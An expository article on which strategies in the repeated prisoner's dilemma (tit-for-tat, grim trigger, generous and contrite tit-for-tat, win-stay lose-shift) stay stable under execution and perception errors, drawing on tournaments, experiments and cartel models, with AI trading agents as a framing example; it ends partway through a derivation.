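# Which strategies stay stable when AI agents interact repeatedly and can mistake cooperation for defection

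## Repeated games, mistaken moves and why tit-for-tat breaks down

Two automated agents ship each other a batch of goods every morning, and each could save money by sending junk. Both follow the rule of sending junk only if the other sent junk the day before. For months, both send sound goods. Then one agent's inspection software wrongly records a sound batch as junk, so that agent sends junk the next morning. Its partner, which has done nothing wrong, retaliates a day later, and the two are now in a cycle of retaliation that neither intended to start.

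Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, models repeated dealings between the same agents as a repeated game. The threat of later retaliation can lead two self-interested agents to cooperate without a court or contract. Economists, biologists and political scientists have long studied what happens to this cooperation when agents misread each other or act in ways they did not intend. The political scientist Robert Axelrod did more than anyone to popularise repeated games. Axelrod (1992) recalled in *Citation Classic Commentary* that his interest began with international politics, especially the risk of nuclear war. Language models now negotiate, coordinate and decide on behalf of their users, as Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) note in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, and researchers compare the models'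 behaviour with the same few strategies from the older theory.

### The game and its repetition

A single day's trade has the form of a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without knowing the other's choice. The customary payoffs are these, with the points going to the player whose moves label the rows:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
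| **Defect** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Yet two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. The definition requires T > R > P > S, and work on repeated play usually adds that R must exceed the average of T and S, so that two players cannot gain by taking turns exploiting each other. The absolute size of the payoffs doesn't matter to the theory because, as Han and colleagues explain, multiplying all four by ten leaves every best reply and every equilibrium unchanged.

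In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. To explain the game to an audience of psychologists, Albert Tucker made up the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997).

Repetition matters because players can base each move on earlier ones. Players weight the next round's points by multiplying them by the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1. δ can also represent the probability of another round, so δ = 0.9 means a game lasts ten rounds on average. The end has to be uncertain because if both players know that round 100 is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. Their moves in round 99 then can't affect what follows, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning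 applies to every earlier round.

Four strategies come up often. Always-defect and always-cooperate ignore what the other player does. Tit-for-tat, which the two trading agents use, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last observed move. Grim trigger cooperates until it observes a defection, then defects forever.

How patient must a player be for these threats to work? Take grim trigger first, with no errors. Two players who cooperate for ever each earn R + δR + δ²R and so on, which sums to R/(1 − δ). A player who defects today collects T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Honesty pays at least as well when

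δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

Tit-for-tat punishes each defection for one round only, and that opens up a cheaper way to cheat: defect once, accept the punishment, and carry on as before. The cheat gains T − R = 2 points today. Tomorrow it cooperates while its partner retaliates, and so gets S where it would have had R, a loss of 3 points that it discounts by δ. Honesty therefore requires 3δ ≥ 2, or

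δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

Permanent defection stops being worthwhile at a discount factor of 1/2 against both tit-for-tat and grim trigger, so for tit-for-tat the higher threshold of 2/3 is the one that binds. Tit-for-tat therefore requires more patient players than grim trigger, because its punishment is milder.

Cooperation is possible under these conditions, but they don't determine which strategy a player should pick. To find out, Axelrod held a tournament in 1980 between fourteen programs by game theorists, and Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, won (Neill, 2001, *Optimality Under Noise*). It won again in a second tournament, although all sixty-three entrants had seen the results of the first. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it never defects first, retaliates at once, forgives as soon as the other side cooperates again, and is easy to read.

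Tit-for-tat's win in Axelrod's second tournament has been reproduced, but it is a limited guide to choosing a strategy. For *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues restored the surviving Fortran programs and reran the contest. Tit-for-tat won again, but they found that the original field had been especially favourable to it. A summary of the work, *A new preprint* (2025), describes a far larger tournament of every available strategy, in which the best of Axelrod's second-tournament entries came only 16th. Almost all of the top fifteen had been trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error. Rankings depend on which strategies compete and on how accurately moves are conveyed. Axelrod's programs always saw exactly what their opponents had done, but Donninger ran a similar tournament in which each move had a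 10% chance of alteration, and tit-for-tat finished sixth of twenty-one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

### What can go wrong, and who sees it

In an implementation error, an agent makes the opposite of the move it intended, and both sides see the move actually made. For example, one of the trading agents orders a sound shipment, but a warehouse robot loads a crate of junk by mistake, and the other agent receives it. In a perception error, the agent makes the move it intended but the other side sees the opposite, as when the inspection software misjudged a sound batch.

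In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber built the first kind of error into a laboratory game played by 384 people. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8, and in the main treatments each intended move had a 1/8 chance of changing to its opposite. Players learned when their own move had changed, but they saw only the move their partner actually made, so they could not tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one.

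Noise can hide real cheating as well as cause false alarms. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* models observers who sometimes mistake defection for cooperation. It includes this error because defectors have a strong incentive to misrepresent what they did.

It makes little difference to a tit-for-tat player whether an agent makes the wrong move or misreads the other's move. The player copies what it observed, so a misreading reverses its next move just as an execution error would. The difference matters for a player that tries to make amends. An agent that notices its own mistake can accept the retaliation without retaliating in turn, but if the other side misreads its cooperation, it doesn't know there is anything to put right.

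Players may judge each other's moves from public or private signals. A public signal is one that both players see. For example, two producers who have agreed to hold back output may both watch the market price. A low price could mean cheating or weak demand, but both see the same price. With private signals, neither player knows what the other received. Evans and Sesmero (2022), in *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the example of a farm cooperative whose members promise one another high quality. A member who delivers poor produce may have shirked or had bad weather, and the others have to judge which from what each of them can observe.

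Suppose two players cooperate and each receives a private signal, good or bad, about the other. *Extortion under Uncertainty* (2014) describes four possible results: both see a good signal, both see a bad one, only the first player sees a bad one, or only the second does. With a public signal, the players at least agree on whether a punishment is due and when it should end. With private signals, a player who starts to punish may look like the aggressor.

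Experiments with people are loosely consistent with this. When noise was public and cooperation gave the partner four times what the cooperator gave up, Fudenberg and colleagues measured cooperation of 78% without errors, 82% with an error rate of 1/16 and 59% at 1/8, so only the higher rate visibly reduced it. Evans and Sesmero added a random shock to each player's points and gave each player a rough private signal of how the partner had fared. Cooperation fell, and players who had mostly used tit-for-tat under clear observation shifted towards always-defect and, among conditional strategies, towards grim trigger. Evans and Sesmero attribute this to players fearing that they were missing their partner's defections and expecting their own to go unnoticed. The experiments also differ in payoffs and amount of noise, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of private signals.

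### Three meanings of "stable"

Writers on repeated games call a strategy stable for quite different reasons, and many disputes about tit-for-tat turn on the word.

In the narrowest sense, a pair of strategies is stable if it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could earn more by changing only its own strategy. Without errors, tit-for-tat against itself is an equilibrium when δ is at least 2/3. This is a weak test of stability, because always-defect against itself passes at every δ, and results known as folk theorems show that patient players can support almost any level of cooperation in equilibrium.

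Biologists ask about populations. If nearly everyone plays one strategy and a small group arrives playing another, does the group die out? A strategy that resists every such group is evolutionarily stable. John Maynard Smith's condition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) sets out, is that natives must earn more against natives than the newcomers do or, if those payoffs tie, must earn more against newcomers than newcomers earn among themselves. To follow a population over time, theorists use the replicator dynamics:

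next share = present share × (the strategy's average payoff ÷ the population's average payoff).

Suppose we apply the equation to a population of only tit-for-tat and always-defect players, with δ = 0.9. Over a whole game, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each and two defectors earn 10 each. When the two types meet, the defector earns 14 and the tit-for-tat player 9. If tit-for-tat has share x, its players average 9 + 21x points and the defectors average 10 + 4x. Tit-for-tat's share therefore grows when x exceeds 1/17, or about 6%. If it starts at 10%, one step of the equation raises it to 10.6%, and it then grows faster.

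In a population of tit-for-tat and always-cooperate players, everyone earns 30, so selection favours neither strategy and their shares change by chance, a process called neutral drift. A lone defector earns 50 from each unconditional cooperator it meets and 14 from each tit-for-tat player, so it earns more than they do once unconditional cooperators exceed four-ninths of the population. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, treat this drift as a weakness separate from the trouble with errors. In the error-free game, no strategy meets Maynard Smith's condition, because some other strategy always behaves identically towards it and so earns the same.

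The remaining sense is recovery, which means that two players of the same strategy return to cooperation after a rare mistake. Yi and colleagues define this formally by requiring that a strategy's average payoff against its own copy approach R as the error rate approaches zero.

A strategy can have one of these properties and lack the others. Two players who always cooperate recover from any mistaken defection in one round, but always-cooperate is not an equilibrium, and defectors can invade as soon as they appear. Always-defect is an equilibrium and resists invasion by small groups of tit-for-tat players, but it has no cooperation to recover. Yi and colleagues looked for strategies that recover from errors, cannot be repeatedly exploited, and exploit unconditional cooperators to prevent drift. No strategy that remembers at most one round meets all three criteria.

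### How tit-for-tat fails

The documentation of Axelrod-Python, an open-source library for running these tournaments, prints a short match between two tit-for-tat players under noise in Axelrod-Python's *Include noise*. C stands for cooperation and D for defection:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player | C | C | C | D | C | D | C | D | D | D |
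| Second player | C | C | C | C | D | C | D | D | D | D |

In round 4, the first player defects by mistake. The second player copies that defection in round 5, while the first copies the second's cooperation from round 4. They keep alternating, with one defecting and the other cooperating, until round 8, when the second player defects by mistake instead of cooperating. Both players then copy each other's defection in every remaining round. Each finishes with 22 points, compared with 30 for ten rounds of mutual cooperation.

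The second error could have restored cooperation. During the alternation, one player is due to defect and the other to cooperate. If the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating. If the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, both keep defecting. Tit-for-tat players therefore need another error to end a feud, and that error is equally likely to make it worse.

The injured player would do better to ignore the first defection. With δ = 0.9, retaliating and then alternating for ever is worth 5/(1 − 0.81), or about 26.3 points, while cooperating at once is worth 30. A sensible player would therefore rather not carry out the threat that supports cooperation. Game theorists say that tit-for-tat is not subgame perfect, meaning that it stops being a best reply after some histories of play. Errors always lead two tit-for-tat players into such histories eventually,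 though the players would never reach them otherwise.

How bad does it get? Let ε be the chance that a move comes out reversed, independently for each player and each round. After any round the pair is in one of four states, CC, CD, DC or DD, with the first player's move written first. Without errors CC leads to CC, DD to DD, and CD and DC lead to each other. Errors add the other transitions, and the result is what mathematicians call a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present one:

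| From / to | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | (1−ε)² | ε(1−ε) | ε(1−ε) | ε² |
| **CD** | ε(1−ε) | ε² | (1−ε)² | ε(1−ε) |
| **DC** | ε(1−ε) | (1−ε)² | ε² | ε(1−ε) |
| **DD** | ε² | ε(1−ε) | ε(1−ε) | (1−ε)² |

Each row adds up to 1, as it must, because the pair has to go somewhere. Here each column adds up to 1 as well. Suppose then that the four states are equally likely in some round. The chance of being in any given state next round is a quarter of its column's sum, which is again a quarter, so equal frequencies reproduce themselves. As long as ε lies strictly between 0 and 1, every entry in the table is positive, and a chain of that sort settles into a single long-run distribution wherever it starts. In the long run the players spend a quarter of their time in each state, and each averages

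(R + S + T + P)/4 = (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

Two players who chose their moves by tossing coins would do as well. The error rate doesn't affect this result, so one mistake in a million moves leads to the same average payoff of 2.25 as one in ten.

The error rate determines how fast cooperation declines. From a cooperative start, the chance that a given player cooperates in round t is 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)ᵗ/2. At a 1% error rate, that chance is 68% after 50 rounds and just over 50% after 200. Short relationships may therefore end before much goes wrong. With δ = 0.9 and 1% errors, tit-for-tat players earn a discounted average of 2.90 points a round, only slightly less than 3. For more patient players, with δ = 0.99, the average drops to 2.53. Patience is needed for the threat of retaliation to work, but it also makes players give more weight to the later rounds, when feuds are more common.

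Errors also undo the other forms of stability. An unconditional cooperator among tit-for-tat players never retaliates after a mistaken defection, so at a 1% error rate it averages about 2.96 per round in the long run, while the tit-for-tat players average 2.25 with one another. A patient tit-for-tat player would therefore gain by switching to always-cooperate, so tit-for-tat is no longer in equilibrium with itself. Always-cooperate now spreads by selection, whereas without errors it spread only by drift, and defectors can then spread too.

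Tit-for-tat does even worse when players take turns, as in exchanging favours. Neill shows that, in this setting, a single accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players leads straight to continuous mutual punishment, at 1 point a turn.

### How grim trigger fails

Under grim trigger, one defection by either side ends cooperation for good. The chance that at least one of the two moves goes wrong in a given round is 1 − (1 − ε)², or 2ε − ε², which is close to 2ε for small ε. Cooperation therefore lasts about 1/(2ε) rounds, or roughly 50 at a 1% error rate and 5 at 10%. After that, both players defect except when they make an error, and at a 1% error rate they average about 1.03 points per round. Tit-for-tat players, by contrast, sometimes return to cooperation by accident.

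Simulations support this. When Bruce Linster let simple strategies compete and evolve without errors, grim trigger generally grew to more than half of the population. In comparable simulations by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, where every player could make mistakes, it did not succeed. The difference is probably due to how sharply grim trigger's performance drops once errors occur, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

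### Three responses

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) describes three ways to deal with mistaken moves. The first is to add generosity to tit-for-tat, so that a player forgives some defections. The second is to add contrition, so that a player who defects by mistake accepts the punishment. The third is to switch to win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player repeats a move that earned a good payoff and changes one that did not.

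Others would keep punishing, even when everyone knows the evidence is poor. If an innocent explanation is always available and always accepted, cheating goes unpunished, and the threat of punishment no longer keeps both sides honest.

The remaining response, striking first before the other side's suspicion turns into an attack, belongs to a different kind of game. A tit-for-tat feud may last hundreds of rounds, but either side could still end it in the next one. An attack that destroys the other side, or ends its ability to respond, leaves no next round for repairing a mistake, so an agent that fears such an attack cannot wait to see whether it was mistaken.

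## The case for forgiving an apparent defection

If some defections are accidents, two players with no way to return to cooperation will eventually lose it, even if they rarely err. If a pair loses a fixed number of points after each accident and then resumes cooperating, halving the accident rate halves the loss, and players who rarely err earn almost the full 3 points a round. But if the damage lasts until another accident happens to undo it, the average stays low at any error rate, as with tit-for-tat's 2.25. The case for forgiveness rests on this difference in points rather than on kindness. Between two players who both want to cooperate, every retaliation punishes a player who meant no harm and usually provokes another retaliation.

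Forgiveness can improve a strategy's score even when no move is made by mistake. In *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, Axelrod (2000) recalled that 39 entries in the second tournament never defected first, and that grim trigger scored worst of them. Some programs occasionally defected to test whether the other program would retaliate. Grim trigger then defected for the rest of the game, the other program eventually stopped cooperating, and both scored badly.

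Most work on noise concerns three ways to restore cooperation. In the table, both players cooperate in the first round, and one defects by mistake in the second. Two cooperators together earn 6 points a round, and the last column shows how many points the pair falls short of that in total.

| Strategy | Player who errs | Partner | Points the pair loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C D C D C … | C C D C D … | 1 per round until the next error |
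| Generous tit-for-tat (one possible course) | C D C C C | C C D C C | 3 on average |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | C D C C C | C C D C C | 2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C D D C C | C C D C C | 5 |

### Generous tit-for-tat

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after cooperation, and after a defection it cooperates with a fixed probability g. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, trace the strategy to work by Molander in 1985 and by Nowak and Sigmund in 1992. If both players use g = 1/3 and one defects by mistake, the other retaliates with probability 2/3. If it does, the player who made the mistake retaliates in the next round with the same probability, and so on. A mistake therefore leads to two retaliations on average, and to five or more only 13% of the time.

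Why forgive a third of defections and not half? A cheat can exploit forgiveness in two ways, and each puts a ceiling on g. It can defect once and then behave, which gains T − R = 2 points at once. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − g, and the cheat, now cooperating, gets S where it would have had R, a loss of 3 points. The single defection doesn't pay as long as 3(1 − g) ≥ 2, or g ≤ 1/3. Alternatively, the cheat can defect in every round. It then collects 5 points whenever the generous player forgives and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1 + 4g, which is no better than a cooperator's 3 points as long as g ≤ 1/2. The lower ceiling is the one that matters:

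g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3.

This assumes very patient players and rare errors. If players discount future payoffs by a factor δ per round, the maximum probability of forgiving a single defection becomes 1 − 2/(3δ). It falls as players become less patient, from 26% at δ = 0.9 to zero at δ = 2/3, where even plain tit-for-tat only just deters cheating.

To find how much cooperation survives, let p be the chance that a player cooperates after the other's cooperation, and q the chance that it cooperates after a defection. If both players cooperate in a share x of rounds, then x = px + q(1 − x), which gives

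x = q/(1 − p + q).

When moves misfire at rate ε, p is 1 − ε. A player cooperates after a defection either because it chose to forgive and made the move it intended, or because it chose to retaliate and its move misfired, so q = g(1 − ε) + (1 − g)ε. With g = 1/3 and a 1% error rate, q is 0.337, and the players cooperate in 97% of rounds and average 2.97 points a round. At a 10% error rate, they cooperate in 79% of rounds and average 2.74 points. For tit-for-tat, g is zero, so q = ε and x = 1/2 at any error rate above zero.

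Misreading a move reduces cooperation slightly less than making the wrong move by accident, because the player who misreads may forgive a defection that never happened. If players misread moves at the same two rates and make no other errors, the cooperation rates are 98% and 86%. Generous tit-for-tat works without information about who made a mistake or what kind it was, and neither of the other two repairs restores cooperation as easily after both kinds of error.

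The right amount of generosity depends on whom a player meets. Nowak and Sigmund found that generous tit-for-tat prevails in populations subject to error. In the philosopher Patrick Grim's spatial version of their model, the favoured strategy forgave two-thirds of defections, twice the ceiling given above.

At that ceiling, a player who cheats once does as well as one who cooperates. Boerlijst and colleagues show that a player can also fix its partner's long-run average payoff, whatever the partner does. At the payoffs used here, one such "equalizer" always cooperates after its partner cooperates. If the partner defected, it cooperates with probability 1/3 after cooperating itself and 2/3 after defecting itself. Every partner then averages 3 points. Equalizers are a special case of zero-determinant strategies, which force a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs. Equalizers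 are a poor way to protect cooperation. Two equalizers are in Nash equilibrium, but Boerlijst and colleagues point out that neither has any reason to keep its strategy. A partner that always defects still averages 3 points against the equalizer described here, while the equalizer averages half a point.

### Contrite tit-for-tat

A generous player forgives deliberate defections as readily as mistaken ones. Contrite tit-for-tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, avoids this by tracking whether each player is in good or bad standing. Both players start in good standing, and cooperating always preserves or restores it. Defecting puts a player in bad standing unless the defection was provoked, meaning that the player was in good standing and the other player was not. A contrite player defects when provoked and otherwise cooperates.

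A player that defects by accident is in bad standing. In the next round it cooperates, which restores its standing, while its partner retaliates without losing its own. Both are then in good standing and cooperate. Each player earns 5 points over the two disrupted rounds instead of 6.

Neither player would gain by departing from this. The injured partner gets 5 points by retaliating against a player who is about to cooperate and only 3 by letting the matter drop, whereas under plain tit-for-tat it would rather not retaliate. The player who erred could defect again and get 1 point instead of 0, but it would stay in bad standing, face another retaliation and lose 3 points in the next round. A player with δ above 1/3 should therefore accept the punishment.

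Standing can preserve information that a fixed-length record of recent moves loses. If two players have been retaliating in turn for longer than either can remember, their recent moves look the same from both sides, but only the player who started the exchange is in bad standing. Boerlijst and colleagues conclude that no strategy that remembers only a finite number of past moves can reproduce contrite tit-for-tat.

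Contrite tit-for-tat depends on both players agreeing about who is in good standing, and a perception error destroys that agreement. Suppose the two trading agents from the opening example use this rule, and one agent's inspection software misrecords a sound batch as junk. That agent sends junk the next day and, by its own records, remains in good standing. Its partner's records show an unprovoked defection, so the partner retaliates the day after, also in good standing by its own records. The first agent sees this as a second unprovoked defection. The two then retaliate in turn, as two tit-for-tat players would, averaging 2.5 points a round until another error interrupts them.

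### Win-stay, lose-shift

Win-stay, lose-shift, sometimes called Pavlov or perfect tit-for-tat, repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 points and changes it after earning 1 or 0. If one of two players using this strategy defects by mistake, it earns 5 and defects again, while its partner earns 0 and switches to defection. In the next round both defect, earn 1 point each, and switch back to cooperation. The players therefore cooperate again two rounds after the mistake, without relying on chance or keeping a record of standing.

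The strategy also recovers from misreadings. A player who mistakes its partner's cooperation for defection believes it earned 0, so it switches to defecting against a partner who is still cooperating. One round of mutual defection follows, and then both cooperate.

Its weakness is that it may not punish enough. In the accident above, the player who defected earned 5 and then 1, a total of 6, exactly what two rounds of cooperation would have paid. The partner bore the whole loss. To deter a deliberate defection, two rewards must be worth more than a temptation followed by a punishment:

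2R > T + P.

Here both sides equal 6. With any discounting, the defector comes out ahead because its higher payoff comes first. Deterrence requires 3 + 3δ > 5 + δ, which no δ below 1 satisfies. With a modest change in the payoffs, such as lowering T to 4.5, the strategy would deter a defection whenever δ exceeded 0.75.

Always-defect exploits this. It earns 5 points, pushes its partner into defection, earns 1, and then earns 5 again when the partner switches back. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, calculated how rare implementation errors affect these matches. At the payoffs used here and an error rate of ε, their formulas give always-defect 3 − 1.5ε points a round against win-stay, lose-shift, which earns 3 − 5ε against itself. At a 1% error rate, always-defect earns 2.985 points a round among win-stay, lose-shift players, who earn 2.95 with each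 other.

A longer punishment closes this gap. Boerlijst and colleagues describe a variant, prudent Pavlov, that returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. A defector then gets 5, 1 and 1 points over three rounds, a total of 7, where cooperation would have earned 9. The strategy is evolutionarily stable at these payoffs for δ above about 0.62. It recovers from both misfires and misreadings. Because it labels only its own defections, the two players have no shared record to disagree about. But each accident reduces the pair's combined score by 9 points, and a player who always defects still gets 5 points from prudent Pavlov every third round.

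### Noisy tournaments

Wu and Axelrod tested the three repairs by adding noise to the field of Axelrod's second tournament, whose entrants had written their programs for a game without errors. They also ran an ecological simulation, in which strategies that score well become more common. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit-for-tat did even better against players that had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust, and Axelrod adds that a generous version of it did no better. This is probably because any program that persistently defected could score 5 points against it every other round.

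The tournament supports modifying tit-for-tat to handle noise, but it doesn't show that these modifications are the best available. Wu and Axelrod tested only implementation errors, the only kind of noise that contrition can repair. The mix of entries had also favoured tit-for-tat from the start, and Knight and colleagues found that some of the lesser-known entries do well under noise.

### What people do

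Fudenberg and colleagues separate two habits that generous tit-for-tat combines. They call a player lenient if it doesn't retaliate after a first defection, and forgiving if it does retaliate but later returns to cooperation. When cooperating gave the partner four times what it cost, their subjects behaved as follows:

| Chance that a move misfires | Cooperated after a partner's first defection | Resumed cooperation after cooperation had broken down |
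|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 66% | 32% |

Noise made people much more patient with each other. Many wrote afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt and started defecting only after two or three defections. They rarely forgave at random, which is how generous tit-for-tat works. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which strategies best fitted each person's moves, and most of the leniency came from strategies that depend on more than the last round. A typical example was tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. The researchers found no sign that anyone played win-stay, lose-shift, even with payoffs that made it an equilibrium.

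Lenient strategies also scored well when cooperation brought a large enough benefit. Fudenberg and colleagues simulated how each strategy would have scored against the mix of strategies their subjects used. At the highest benefit and an error rate of 1/8, tit-for-two-tats scored 29.7 points per game, tit-for-tat 29.0, grim trigger 24.0 and always-defect 21.0. When cooperation gave the partner only one and a half times what the cooperator gave up, always-defect scored 3.7 points and tit-for-two-tats 1.5.

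To test whether people forgive out of generosity rather than calculation, the experimenters also had each subject divide money with a stranger who had no say in the matter. Those who gave more were no more likely to be lenient. But the leniency in this group went unexploited partly because nobody had learned to exploit it. A player who opened with a defection and then played tit-for-two-tats would have scored slightly more than any strategy people actually used.

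Those subjects saw what their partner had done, but in the experiment by Evans and Sesmero, 36 of the 80 subjects had to infer their partner's move from noisy payoffs and signals. When the payoff was consistent with either move, they guessed wrong about a third of the time. Cooperation started near 60% both in this group and in the group with clear payoffs. Over all rounds, the group with clear payoffs cooperated 68% of the time and the group with noisy payoffs 40%, and the gap widened as subjects gained experience.

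Players in Evans and Sesmero's study were hardly more forgiving with noise than without, cooperating after 15% of perceived defections with noise and 14% without. Evans and Sesmero suggest that some players under noise gave their partners the benefit of the doubt, because cooperation after a perceived defection made up 8.3% of all decisions with noise and 4.4% without. But players under noise also perceived many more defections. Their response to apparent cooperation changed more, as they defected after it 36% of the time with noise and 9% without. Fear of having missed a defection and hope of cheating unnoticed could both explain this. Forgiving apparent defections would not address either motive, since both arise before anyone has seen a defection.

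### Do forgiving players let defectors in?

The main objection to forgiveness concerns populations: it may help unconditional cooperators to spread, and they let defectors in.

Imhof and colleagues modelled an evolving population in which players make errors and new strategies occasionally appear. When the available strategies were always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat, the population drifted from tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation, and defectors then took over. In the long run, defectors dominated nearly all the time.

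Generosity makes it easier for defectors to invade when some players cooperate unconditionally. In very long games with few errors, a defector averages 2.33 points against generous tit-for-tat with g = 1/3 and 5 against an unconditional cooperator, so it outearns both once unconditional cooperators exceed a quarter of the population. With plain tit-for-tat instead, the threshold is half. Generosity also makes it harder to recover from a takeover by defectors. A small group of tit-for-tat players can grow among defectors when games are long, but generous players lose points to every defector they meet and must exceed a third of the population to outearn them.

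Errors give an unconditional cooperator an advantage among plain tit-for-tat players, but generosity removes most of it. If generous players forgive a defection with probability 1/3 and the error rate is 1%, they and the unconditional cooperators among them both average 2.97 points per round, so unconditional cooperators can spread only by chance.

A theorem supports the objection. In *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) proved the claim in the title for the game without errors. A pure strategy is one that never randomises. Tit-for-tat, for example, can be invaded. Suppose a few tit-for-two-tats players join a population playing tit-for-tat. Everyone cooperates, so both strategies earn the same. Then a few players arrive using what Boyd and Lorberbaum call suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies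 the other player. Against them, a tit-for-tat player retaliates and the two then take turns defecting, so it averages 2.5 points a round. A tit-for-two-tats player ignores the first defection and earns 3 in every later round, so tit-for-two-tats spreads at tit-for-tat's expense.

Robert Boyd's reply two years later, *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989), shows that errors can make a strategy evolutionarily stable. In the error-free game, strategies can differ in how they would respond to sequences of moves that never occur, and selection can't act on those differences. If every player sometimes errs, every sequence eventually occurs. A strategy that is the best response to itself after each possible sequence then earns strictly more than any rival that departs from it. Boyd proved that a modified tit-for-tat has this property.

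Among players using contrite tit-for-tat, an unconditional cooperator loses points when its partners defect by accident, but never collects the 5 points it would get by retaliating. At a 1% error rate, it averages 2.96 points, while contrite players average 2.98 with one another. Mistakes create this difference in payoff, which lets selection remove unconditional cooperators before defectors can exploit them. *Trembles may support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma game* similarly reports that errors make some conditionally cooperative strategies stable, provided that the benefits of cooperation are neither too low nor too high.

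Boyd's argument poses a problem for advocates of forgiveness, because always-defect meets the same condition for stability. Mistakes can make cooperation stable once it exists, but they stabilise mutual defection too. Whether a population escapes from defection depends on which strategies appear and in what numbers. Boerlijst and colleagues started 100 simulated populations from always-defect, with a small rate of implementation errors and a temptation of 5.5 points. All of them ended in cooperation, 79 with contrite tit-for-tat or close relatives of it. With a temptation of 3.5 points, 91 of 100 ended in cooperation. The simulations did not include perception errors, which cause contrite players to fall back into feuds.

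For generous tit-for-tat, Imhof and colleagues' results suggest forgiving considerably less than the formula allows. They added it to a population of 10,000 alongside always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift, with a cost of cooperation of 1 and a benefit b to the partner. In such a game the ceiling on forgiveness is 1 − 1/b. The table gives the share of time that the population spent in generous tit-for-tat and in always-defect:

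| Defections forgiven | b = 1.5 (ceiling 1/3) | b = 2 (ceiling 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 63% generous, 36% defecting | 67% generous, 30% defecting |
| 1/3 | 4% generous, 95% defecting | 49% generous, 46% defecting |
| 1/2 | 1% generous, 98% defecting | 6% generous, 89% defecting |

At b = 2.5, win-stay, lose-shift dominated more than 90% of the time, regardless of how generous its rival was. At lower values of b, generous players remained competitive only when they forgave less often than the ceiling rate. At the ceiling, a player who always defects earns as much against generous players as they earn against one another, and it earns more than they do against other defectors.

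## The case for punishing even when nobody may have cheated

Forgiveness must be limited because a partner that can count on it will cheat. Economists who study cartels examined the same problem by asking how much punishment an agreement needs when the evidence of cheating is poor. They concluded that cartel members must sometimes punish each other even when nobody has cheated.

### Price wars

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members agree to limit output but see only the market price. Firms that let algorithms set their prices may be in the same position. Because a low price may reflect weak demand instead of cheating, the cartel settles on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, all the members compete freely for a fixed number of periods, then limit output again.

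No firm in this equilibrium ever cheats. Every price war follows a fall in demand, and the firms know that they are punishing one another even though nobody cheated. They still do it because, if low prices had no consequences, each firm could overproduce and blame weak demand. No firm wants to stay out of a price war alone, since it would be restricting its sales while its rivals sold all they could.

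### How much punishment is enough

A version with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs is simple enough to solve. Suppose the players never see each other's moves, only a public signal that is good or bad. The signal is bad with probability ε if both cooperate, and with a higher probability η if one defects. After a bad signal, the players consult a random draw that both can see, such as a published lottery number. With probability φ they both defect from then on, and otherwise they keep cooperating.

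Let v be a player's average payoff per round, with later rounds discounted. The player earns 3 points now. From the next round on, it can expect v again or, with probability εφ, 1 point a round for ever:

v = 3(1 − δ) + δ[(1 − εφ)v + εφ], which gives v = 1 + 2(1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δεφ).

A player who cheats gains 2 points today. Cheating also raises the chance of a bad signal from ε to η, and so raises the chance of punishment by φ(η − ε). Punishment takes v − 1 points from every later round. Cooperation therefore holds if

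2(1 − δ) ≤ δφ(η − ε)(v − 1),

and putting in the value of v reduces this to

1 − δ ≤ δφ(η − 2ε).

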